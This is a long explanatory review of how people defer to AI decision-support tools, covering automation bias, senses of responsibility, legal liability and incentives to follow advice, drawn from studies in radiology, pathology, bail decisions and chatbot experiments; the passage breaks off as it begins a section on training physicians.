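# Deferring to AI decision-support tools: how judgment shifts to the machine, who is liable, and what design can do

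## What does it mean to hand responsibility to a decision-support tool?

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person information, a score or a recommendation for a decision that the person formally makes. Radiologists use such tools to look for bleeding on brain scans, pilots to detect faults in flight, and weapons crews to identify targets. A decision is automated if no human takes part in it, or if the human's part is too minor to count in law. The user of a decision-support tool, by contrast, can disagree with it, approves the result and is accountable for it afterwards. In practice, this distinction is less clear because people often adopt the advice unchanged, for reasons that range from well-earned trust to a shortage of time. The decision is then recorded as a human one, although the software had largely determined it.

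People use the phrase "handing responsibility to the machine" for several different changes. The user may stop judging the case for herself, she may feel less answerable for the outcome, or a court may look to someone else for compensation. Each change can happen without the others, and much of the trouble with decision-support tools arises when it does.

When a patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke, doctors need to know whether a clot has blocked an artery or a vessel has burst. The drug t-PA can dissolve a clot, but it can also make bleeding much worse. So a radiologist first reads a CT scan of the head, using a tool that marks suspected bleeds. The tool can miss bleeds or raise false alarms. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025), a study across several hospitals, the software detected 95.91% of bleeds and raised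 a false alarm on 12.65% of the scans that had none. The radiologists detected 98.91% and raised a false alarm on 0.17%. The software caught all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists caught all 45 that the software missed. The software did less well in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, where it flagged six of the 12 bleeds that trainee radiologists missed and raised 101 false alarms. In both studies, the tool was worth consulting but unsafe to follow blindly, as is usual with decision support.

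### How much an output settles

The same analysis of the same scan can reach the radiologist in several forms, and the form determines how much work remains for her.

| Output | On the head scan | What the user still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Data display | The image, with contrast adjusted | Whether anything is abnormal, what it is, what to do |
| Flag | A coloured overlay on one region | Whether the region is blood, what else is there, what to do |
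| Score | An 80% probability of a bleed | How high a probability justifies action |
| Ranked options | Bleed, calcification, image artefact, in order of likelihood | Which to accept, and whether the right answer is on the list |
| Single recommendation | "Withhold t-PA" | Whether to comply |
| Default | A draft report of "no bleed" that goes out unless she edits it | Whether to step in at all |

The data display, the flag and the score are descriptive outputs because they report a finding or a risk and leave the action to the user. A single recommendation is a prescriptive output because it names the action. Ranked options can be descriptive or prescriptive, depending on whether they list diagnoses or treatments. Defaults are hard to classify. The draft report in the table only describes the scan, but it determines what happens next because it takes effect if the radiologist does nothing.

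A radiologist who knows that a tool marks most bleeds has some reason to think an unmarked scan shows no bleed. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) distinguishes compliance, which is reacting to an alarm, from reliance, which is taking the lack of an alarm to mean that all is well. Different factors drive the two responses, so a user can be sceptical of alarms and still rely heavily on their absence.

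Engineers have ranked automation on scales like this since 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A decision-support tool can do nearly all of the acquiring and analysing and still leave the choice to the user. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that a single scale treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control, although a designer can aim for high levels of both. The objection applies to the table above, which ranks outputs by how much they settle, because a user's control also depends on time, information and the means to check. A default that the radiologist can review at leisure may give her more control than a recommendation with a countdown.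 Cummings (2006) recounts in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that operators of US Patriot missile systems in Iraq had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution.

### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

Concern about handing responsibility to machines began in control rooms and cockpits. Human error caused many aviation accidents, so the industry and US federal agencies pushed to automate flight systems, and computers took on fuel calculations, navigation and fault detection as well as much of the flying. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers who think of the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate and the job of watching the machine.

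Bainbridge thought that asking people to monitor an automated system was close to hopeless. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Skills also fade without practice, so operators are rusty when the plant malfunctions and they have to take over. And if managers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good basis for rejecting its decisions. Most of the paper concerns machines that act, but Bainbridge also warned that operators who follow a machine's advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in thinking.

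In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied the problem in the laboratory and named it automation bias. It is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves and to discount evidence against it. This bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a tool. The radiologist makes one if the tool marks a harmless calcification as a bleed and she reports it as one, so that a patient who needed t-PA goes without it. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when she passes an unmarked scan that contains a bleed.

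An experiment that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation* shows both. Eighty students flew simulated flights, tracking a target, watching gauges and responding to 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them. Students without the aid, who had to watch the gauges anyway, missed 0.18. At six other points, the aid directed an action that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Although the aid introduced new errors, it prevented more, and correct responses rose from about 84 in 100 to about 89.

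The comparison with unaided students matters because a single mistake seldom reveals its cause. Radiologists missed bleeds before they had software, so one who passes an unmarked scan with a bleed in it may have relied on the tool, or she may simply not have seen the blood. Automation bias shows up reliably in averages across people with and without a tool, but it is hard to decide afterwards whether it caused a particular mistake. Following a tool is also not a bias in itself. If software is right more often than its user, and she has no other way to judge a case, deferring to it gives it appropriate weight, even though she will sometimes repeat its mistakes.

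### Four senses of responsibility

Legal philosophers, notably H. L. A. Hart, have separated meanings of "responsible" that everyday speech blurs, and Douer and Meyer apply the distinctions to work with machines. Role responsibility comes with a job. A radiologist, for example, must read the scan and sign the report, and she answers to others for doing so. Causal responsibility is what she contributed to the outcome. Legal responsibility, or liability, means that a court can penalize someone or make them pay compensation. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) explains that it usually has a causal condition and an epistemic one: the person's actions must have contributed to the harm, and she must have understood the situation well enough to act otherwise.

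These kinds of responsibility can fall on different people. A manufacturer may be strictly liable for a defective product, without proof of fault, even if none of its staff did anything blameworthy. A radiologist may have full role responsibility for a diagnosis that software largely determines. If the software is also opaque to her, she may not meet the epistemic condition for moral responsibility. Some philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

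Douer and Meyer put a number on causal responsibility. Write Y for the tool's output and X for the user's action. Their measure is

R = H(X | Y) / H(X)

where H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. R is the share of the uncertainty about the user's action that remains for an observer who already knows the tool's output. If the radiologist reports a bleed exactly when the tool flags one, R is 0. If her reports bear no relation to the flags, R is 1. Suppose the tool flags half the scans in a test set and she agrees with it nine times in ten, on flagged and unflagged scans alike. R is then about 0.47. If she agrees 99 times in 100, it drops to about 0.08. The measure captures what she adds to the tool and says little about how hard she looked: a careful radiologist who reads every scan unaided, and whose reports happen to match a very accurate tool, also scores close to zero.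 For someone designing a hospital's procedures that may be the right question all the same, since it shows how much difference the human reading makes.

### What moves when a tool advises

Role responsibility normally stays where it was. When a hospital buys a tool to help read scans, the radiologist still signs the report. But the judgment itself, the user's feeling of responsibility, and legal liability can each shift.

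Judgment shifts to a decision-support tool when the user's action comes to depend on its output, but it does not always shift as far as it should. Douer and Meyer had 60 students sort defective items from intact ones with the help of a red or green light. Students who could barely tell the items apart but had an accurate light would have kept 12% of the causal responsibility if they had followed the best policy. They kept 46%, and did worse than if they had always obeyed the light.

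People's sense of responsibility only loosely matches their share of the judgment. Students in the same experiment gave themselves less credit when the aid was better, roughly in line with their actual contribution. But their ratings depended most on how capable the system seemed to them, and less on their measured contribution. Faas and colleagues varied how much choice users had while keeping their role the same. Their 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, and a support system left six, four, two or only one of them selectable. Every participant could also reject all the actions, and in the last emergency the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants with one selectable action felt less morally responsible for a crash than the rest. The researchers found no difference among those with two, four or six.

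Although these participants felt less responsible, their ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change, so some of the responsibility may have disappeared rather than transferred to someone else. Cummings coined the term "moral buffer" for the distance that an interface can put between people and the consequences of their actions, chiefly with weapons in mind. The students in Skitka's study who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, which hints that such distance goes with worse work. However, they answered that question after the flights, so the feeling may have been an excuse for the errors rather than their cause.

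Onlookers are less forgiving than users. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked people to divide responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser. A score of 50 meant an equal split, and higher scores put more responsibility on the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average score was about 38 for a human adviser and 36 for an AI. People therefore held the decision-maker mostly responsible, and very slightly more so when the adviser was an AI.

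Suppose the radiologist gives a scan a quicker look than usual because the tool has marked nothing, and she signs it off without noticing a bleed. Part of the judgment has moved to the software, and she may feel only half responsible for the miss. Her legal liability does not necessarily shift with it. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review covering the UK and Ireland, observed in 2020 that courts had seemed reluctant to hold the developer liable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a mock-jury experiment in which participants sided with the patient half of the time when radiologist and AI had both missed the bleed. That fell to a third when the researchers told them how often the AI's negative results were wrong, even though the radiologist's reading of the scan was the same.

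Suppose instead that the tool flags the bleed, and she looks carefully but wrongly decides that the mark is an artefact. This time she has kept the judgment entirely, yet her legal position is worse. The Brown experiment found that the AI hurt the radiologist's defence when it had detected what she had missed. Working radiologists seem to expect this. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used a bleed detector and remained responsible for the final reading. Only two trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression. Four admitted to scrutinising a scan less after a negative result, though people may not notice this habit in themselves. But 21 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool, and one wrote that it could "frame" them.

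Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result can affect liability. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gave volunteers acting as jurors a short summary of a case in which the AI flagged a scan, the radiologist found no bleeding, and the patient received t-PA and suffered irreversible brain damage. These facts were the same in both versions of the case, but in one the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, and in the other she read it first without the AI and then again with it. Jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after the single reading, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Because they were volunteers judging a short summary, the figure is weak evidence of how real juries would decide.

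## Why do people defer to automated advice?

There are several reasons a radiologist might fail to report a bleed on a scan that the software didn't flag. She may have been busy, or assumed that the software would have caught anything serious. She may also have had a doubt and dropped it, because missing something the software also missed seemed easier to defend than raising a false alarm. The signed report doesn't show which reason applied, but the remedy depends on it. Reducing her workload would do little if she was worried about blame, and she would need more than legal protection if she never looked at the scan. Psychologists have mostly studied the lapses of attention and judgment, while economists have mostly studied the incentives.

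### Attention, shortcuts and the effort of checking

People cannot watch everything at once, so they tend to stop watching whatever seldom goes wrong. Researchers call this complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. If so, deference should rise with workload, and omission errors should be the typical result, because the user is looking elsewhere when the tool fails.

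The omission errors in Skitka's flight simulation fit this account fairly well, since the students had to track a moving target as well as watch gauges. But if the aid had freed their attention for the target, they should have tracked it better than the students without the aid, and they did not. They also found the work just as hard.

Skitka and Mosier argued that people use automated advice as a shortcut, in place of looking for information and weighing it themselves. This predicts commission errors as well as omissions, even when the contrary evidence is on the screen. In Skitka's study, only one of the students with the aid never followed a wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six. Yet the students underrated the aid, guessing on average that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. So people can follow a tool's advice without believing that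 the tool is especially reliable. Warning them that it makes mistakes may do little to stop this, since these students followed wrong instructions despite such a warning at the outset.

People who take the shortcut might never look at the other instruments, or they might look but give them too little weight compared with the computer. A more prominent gauge would help only those who had not looked.

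Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, point out that automation bias also occurs in people with a single task, which competition for attention cannot easily explain. Earlier researchers had suggested that the difficulty of verifying an output also matters. A radiologist can check a coloured overlay by looking at the region under it, but to check an 80% probability of a bleed she must reread the whole scan. If effort drives deference, she should defer more to the probability than to the overlay, even on a quiet shift. Under both explanations, time pressure should increase deference, but experimenters have found that hurried people rely on automation more in some studies and less in others.

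### Anchoring and fluent answers

Someone who does think about a case can still start from the tool's answer and adjust too little. Psychologists call this anchoring: the first figure a person sees pulls her later estimates towards it. Researchers often measure the pull of advice as

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is her final estimate. If a pathologist thinks that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the tool reports 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice, and a study in which general practitioners judging cancer risk moved 54% of the way towards an AI's.

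In their own experiment, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on it less. Nobody repeated the task unaided, so part of the AI's measured influence may only reflect the experts' estimates becoming more accurate on a second look.

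Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually better than trusting either one, so giving the tool's estimate half the weight is not in itself a mistake. These experts did improve overall with the tool. Anchoring does harm when people give a bad estimate as much weight as a good one. This happened in a minority of cases here, when experts gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

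Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of constructing their own. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps control of the problem. In their view, quick, authoritative-sounding answers encourage surrender, while something odd or awkward in an answer can prompt people to think again. If that is right, users should miss well-written mistakes more often than clumsy ones.

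Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and chose to on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions determined whether it gave a right or a wrong answer. In the first experiment, these participants were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also raised their confidence, even after errors. People who trusted AI more, or enjoyed effortful thinking less, deferred to it more often. Shaw and Nave varied the chatbot's accuracy, the time available and the rewards, but not the chatbot's style, so it is unclear how much its fluency contributed.

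### When deferring is rational

Whether those participants were unwise to use the chatbot depends on how often it was right. Access to it raised scores by 25 points when it was right and lowered them by 15 when it was wrong, so it would raise the average score if it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Most people who consult a chatbot can expect it to be right more often than that.

A similar calculation applies to checking a tool's advice. A check is worth making if

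e × d × L > c

where e is the tool's error rate, d is the chance that a check catches an error, L is the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose an uncaught error costs $10,000, and a check takes $20 of the user's time and finds half of the errors. Checking pays if the tool is wrong more than 0.4% of the time, because 0.004 × 0.5 × $10,000 is $20.

The user seldom bears the whole loss, though. Most of it may fall on a patient, a defendant or an employer. The check may also be less effective than this, especially if the user cannot see how the tool reached its answer. Both changes raise the error rate at which she has a reason to check:

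| Loss the user bears | Chance that a check catches an error | Error rate above which a $20 check pays her |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50% | 0.4% |
| $10,000 | 10% | 2% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 4% |
| $1,000 | 10% | 20% |

Suppose a tool has a 1% error rate and a check catches half of the errors. The check is worth $50 in total to everyone affected, but only $5 to a user who bears a tenth of the loss. If the check costs her $20, she skips it, even though its total benefit exceeds its cost. She may already have an accurate view of the tool, and training her to recognise automation bias would not change what she gains or loses by checking.

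Users also have to estimate the error rate, usually from experience. A user of this tool has about a 60% chance of seeing no errors in her first 50 cases. If that happens and she has checked every case, she has spent $1,000 worth of her time without finding an error.

The formula leaves out the harm a check can do when it leads someone to reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode its wrong advice 44% of the time with one interface and 35% with another, which might suggest a value for d of about 0.4. But they also overrode correct advice 32% and 23% of the time, so much of their apparent error-catching was a general readiness to disagree. Across the experiment, they overrode good advice in 20.8% of all trials and bad advice in only 9.7%, so they would have made more correct decisions by always following the AI.

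Professionals, too, can make worse decisions when they override automated advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied judges who decided on bail with an algorithm's advice. The judges often overrode the advice, so deference is not automatic. But 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than chance. A judge who learned that her own overrides did worse would have good reason to defer more.

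### Advice as cover

People may also follow advice to reduce the blame they will face if they turn out to be wrong. A judge who releases a defendant before trial risks bad press if the defendant then commits a crime. If the judge followed an official recommendation, part of the blame goes to whoever wrote it.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates this effect from the information in the advice. In Kentucky, a court officer phoned the judge soon after an arrest, described the case, and could report whether a points-based checklist rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. The judge then decided within minutes whether to demand money for release. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. Judges could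 override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

If recommendations work only by informing people, this law should have made no difference to judges who already knew the risk level. But if they work by making some mistakes less damaging to the judge, lenient decisions should have become more common where the recommendation applied. Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

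Part of that increase could still have come from information, because the law newly required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that they had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she estimated that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. The effect also appeared among people arrested for minor offences who had none of the checklist's risk factors, even though judges would have learned little from their risk level. Their rate of lenient bail rose about 15 percentage points from 66%.

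These results are strong evidence that a recommendation influences judges beyond the information it provides, but weaker evidence that judges wanted protection from blame. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so some judges may have followed it out of respect for the law, and others to avoid having to give a reason. More lenient bail decisions also did not necessarily reduce the number of people in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Albright measured the first bail decision, only one of the things that determine who stays in jail.

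McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, worked out what happens if people feel worse about a mistake when they made it against advice. Consider a judge who can detain a defendant, which is the safe option, or release him, which is the risky one. Let C₁ be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well and C₂ the cost of releasing someone who offends or fails to appear. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, she should release him if the probability of misconduct is at most

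C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

Now suppose that the tool recommends detention. If she releases him anyway and he offends, she suffers an additional personal cost, D. She will now release him only if the probability is at most

C₁ / (C₁ + C₂ + D)

If C₁ is 1 and C₂ is 3, she should release anyone whose risk is 25% or lower. If D is 6, her limit drops to 10%. Suppose she interprets the recommendation correctly and puts a defendant's risk at 15%. She will wrongly keep him in jail, even though she believes that releasing him would be better for society.

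Without the extra penalty, a recommendation that people interpret correctly cannot make decisions worse on average, because it only adds information. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, with the penalty, there are situations in which any recommendation does more harm than none, because the judge stops acting on what she alone knows. They argue that the distortion is largest in hard cases, where she has a high chance of being wrong whatever she does. One remedy they propose is for the algorithm to give no recommendation when it is unsure.

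The extra penalty for overriding a recommendation may come from outside, as when an override triggers an audit or public anger. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive it from loss aversion, people's tendency to mind losses more than they value equal gains. If the recommended action becomes the benchmark, a judge who departs from it and gets a bad result feels that result as a loss, even if nobody else finds out. An employer could remove the external penalty by changing its audits, but the private regret would remain.

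In Kentucky, the recommendation favoured release, the riskier option, and judges more plausibly followed it because it protected them from blame. If a judge releases a defendant and he offends, everyone can see the mistake, but she can cite the recommendation in her defence. She has little reason to fear overriding the recommendation and detaining someone needlessly, because that mistake usually stays hidden. A defendant in jail has no chance to show that he would have behaved well.

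### What accountability does to automation bias

In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether making people accountable for their work reduces deference, as it should if people defer because they are not trying hard enough. In their study, *Automation Bias*, telling professional pilots in simulated flights that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more, but the researchers found this link only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

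Skitka, Mosier and Burdick got a clearer result with students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who did not. This study became the standard evidence that accountability helps, although Wilkins noted in an Arizona State University thesis that there was little research on accountability in work with machines.

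Later findings support it only in part. Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and told them whether they had been right. This improved their performance, but a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy. Feeling responsible may not be enough either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports a study of self-driving cars in which people generally accepted responsibility for the vehicle, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. Those who trusted the system more were also less likely to stay alert to their surroundings.

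Public scrutiny can increase deference. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that just before competitive partisan elections, bail judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed, so there is little sign that the extra deference made the public safer.

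The difference probably lies in what people have to answer for. In Skitka's laboratory, the experimenters knew the right response to every event, so students looked best when they were right. Voters see crimes committed by people a judge released but almost never learn about needless detentions. A judge who wants their approval has reason to avoid the mistakes they notice, and those mistakes look worse if the tool recommended detention. This explanation combines a few studies from very different settings, and nobody seems to have tested it by having the same people answer to both kinds of audience.

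### Over-trust and blame-shifting

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that people may accept wrong advice because they trust the system too much, make a mistake, or want to avoid responsibility. These reasons can overlap, but a person who trusts the tool too much believes its advice is right or never questions it, while a person avoiding responsibility may follow advice they think is wrong.

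Suppose a user must choose between two options and believes there is a 60% chance that the tool has picked the wrong one. If a mistake is twice as bad for her when she has overridden the tool, following it is still safer for her. If a mistake made on the tool's advice counts as a loss of 1, her expected loss is 0.6 if she follows the tool and 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, if she overrides it. She will override only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the tool is wrong.

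Hiding the tool's advice from everyone who later reviews the decision could show whether a user defers because she over-trusts the tool or because she wants protection from blame. A user who over-trusts it would keep following it, while one who wants protection would start to follow her own judgment, since the advice could no longer protect her. The radiologists whom Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed seem closer to the second kind, because many more of them feared the legal risk of overriding the tool than trusted it over their own first impression.

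The promising remedies for over-trust change what users notice and believe. They include practice on cases where the tool fails, evidence that is easy to check, and interfaces where users give their own answer before seeing the tool's. None of these gives a user who already suspects an error any more reason to act on it. She needs others to treat her mistakes differently, and that change usually has to come from her employer or the law. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* accordingly examines causes of the bias in organisations as well as in users and technical design.

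Harsher penalties may not reduce deference. Doubling the penalty for every mistake gives the user more reason to check the tool's advice, but it does not make her more willing to act on what she finds. Wrongly overriding the tool is still penalized twice as heavily as wrongly following it, so she must still be two-thirds sure the tool is wrong before she overrides it. If reviewers treated both mistakes alike, she would override whenever she thought the tool more likely wrong than right.

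## How often do people follow automated advice that is wrong?

Estimates from experiments range from 7% to about 80%. Much of the spread arises because researchers measure different things. Some report the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, while others report how far accuracy fell, or how many of all decisions changed from right to wrong. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that a tool did much harm, because people often make the same mistakes without it.

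### Mammograms with planted errors

The usual benchmark is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image, which the radiologists thought came from a newly developed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the product some credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

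| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls overstate the harm that the wrong suggestions did. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the scores of about 80% are for people reading with correct help, and they would presumably have scored lower with none. If the inexperienced readers would have got 60% right on their own, for example, then about 20 points of their 60-point fall came from losing good advice and the other 40 from receiving bad advice.

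Taib and colleagues (2026), whose study Sánchez also reviews, did compare readers with and without a tool. They tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast-screening service, who examined 60 cases both ways. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The extra misses with the AI were omission errors. The readers' gaze changed only when the AI's prompts were incorrect. This hints that the prompts affected where they looked as well as how they weighed what they saw, but ten readers are too few to be sure.

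*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a larger simulation with a similar result. Wrong AI advice lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below its baseline. So there is fairly good evidence that wrong advice can make professionals perform worse than they would have alone, though the size of the effect is much less certain.

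### Accepting an error and being misled by it

The highest acceptance rate for wrong advice comes from Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. In the first experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But the chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones that the puzzles are designed to elicit, and people without a chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. If 100 people consult the chatbot and get a wrong answer, about 80 will accept it, but about 54 of the 100 would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. The chatbot therefore accounts for roughly 26 extra mistakes. This assumes that people who choose to consult it are as good at the puzzles as everyone else, though they may be worse.

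A 30-second limit on each puzzle barely changed how often people accepted wrong answers (72.3%, against 74.6% with no limit). In another of the experiments, payments and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that participants overrode from 20% to 42.3%, but most people who consulted a faulty chatbot still followed its advice.

The 7% figure, from the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, measures something much narrower than the 80% figure. Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. They counted automation bias only when an expert who had been correct alone followed an incorrect AI estimate to the wrong side. The 7% is the share of such cases among all the estimates experts made with the AI, including those where the AI was correct and those where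 the expert had already been wrong alone.

Suppose the AI's estimate was on the wrong side of the line for 20% of the images, and the experts alone got 70% of those right. Then the AI could have turned a right answer into a wrong one on only 14% of estimates, and a rate of 7% would mean that this happened in half of those cases. Some experts may also have crossed the line only because people's estimates vary slightly from day to day.

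Even so, the 7% can help a laboratory estimate how many of its results a tool might spoil. Rosbach and colleagues used a working detector that made its own mistakes, so they didn't have to invent plausible errors. An earlier review they cite found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical specialties.

### What expertise protects against

In Dratsch's experiment, experience partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that the protection was closer to complete, although their most senior participants were still in training. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast imaging cases, written as text by ChatGPT and then checked and edited by two radiologists. Each case came with either a sound AI estimate of cancer risk or a misleading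 one that was at least 33 percentage points higher or lower. Each resident saw only one version of a case.

The ten residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, 77.3% of the time with a sound estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. On malignant cases, they made 23 of 25 decisions correctly with sound estimates and 12 of 25 with misleading ones. The other ten residents, who were in their fourth or fifth year and had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose correctly 90.7% of the time with sound estimates and 89.3% with misleading ones.

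Surprisingly, the residents resisted bad advice better than very experienced radiologists did, probably because the tasks differed. The residents read a written description of the findings, and those who knew what the findings meant could see that the estimate didn't fit. Dratsch's readers had to interpret the image themselves before they had anything to compare with the suggestion. Experience may protect people mainly when it gives them a confident answer of their own.

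The residents' ratings of the AI support this. On a scale of one to five, the senior residents' median confidence in the AI's estimates was five when the estimates were sound and one when they were misleading, while the junior residents' median fell only from four to three. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also supports this, reporting that even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a judgment. But the senior residents' near-total resistance to misleading estimates may not hold up elsewhere, because each group had only ten residents and only the two radiologists' opinion defined the right answer.

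Knowledge also matters outside medicine. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers in the United States check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and asked whether it was correct. Scopes are accounting categories that separate a company's direct emissions from those of its electricity and its suppliers. The researchers had planted the errors, and workers caught them at very different rates:

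| Error in the AI's figure | Share that workers caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Right number from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Number that breaks the accounting rules | 31% |

The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, but a worker had to understand them to see the problem. On one table the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of accounting for electricity, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly. These results show that an average rate of "following wrong advice" depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant. They don't show how much the AI misled anyone, because no group did the task without it, and workers who misunderstood the rules might have made the same errors alone.

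Beck and colleagues also required some workers to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy hardly differed from that of the rest (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no difference. Shaw and Nave's participants got immediate feedback as well as money, and the feedback may have helped them more.

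A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered survey questions about AI and automation. Their attitudes to AI predicted performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, so general suspicion helped. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion could easily cause more errors than it prevents.

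### Training doctors to use AI

People without deep expertise might still learn to question a language model through training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 registered physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

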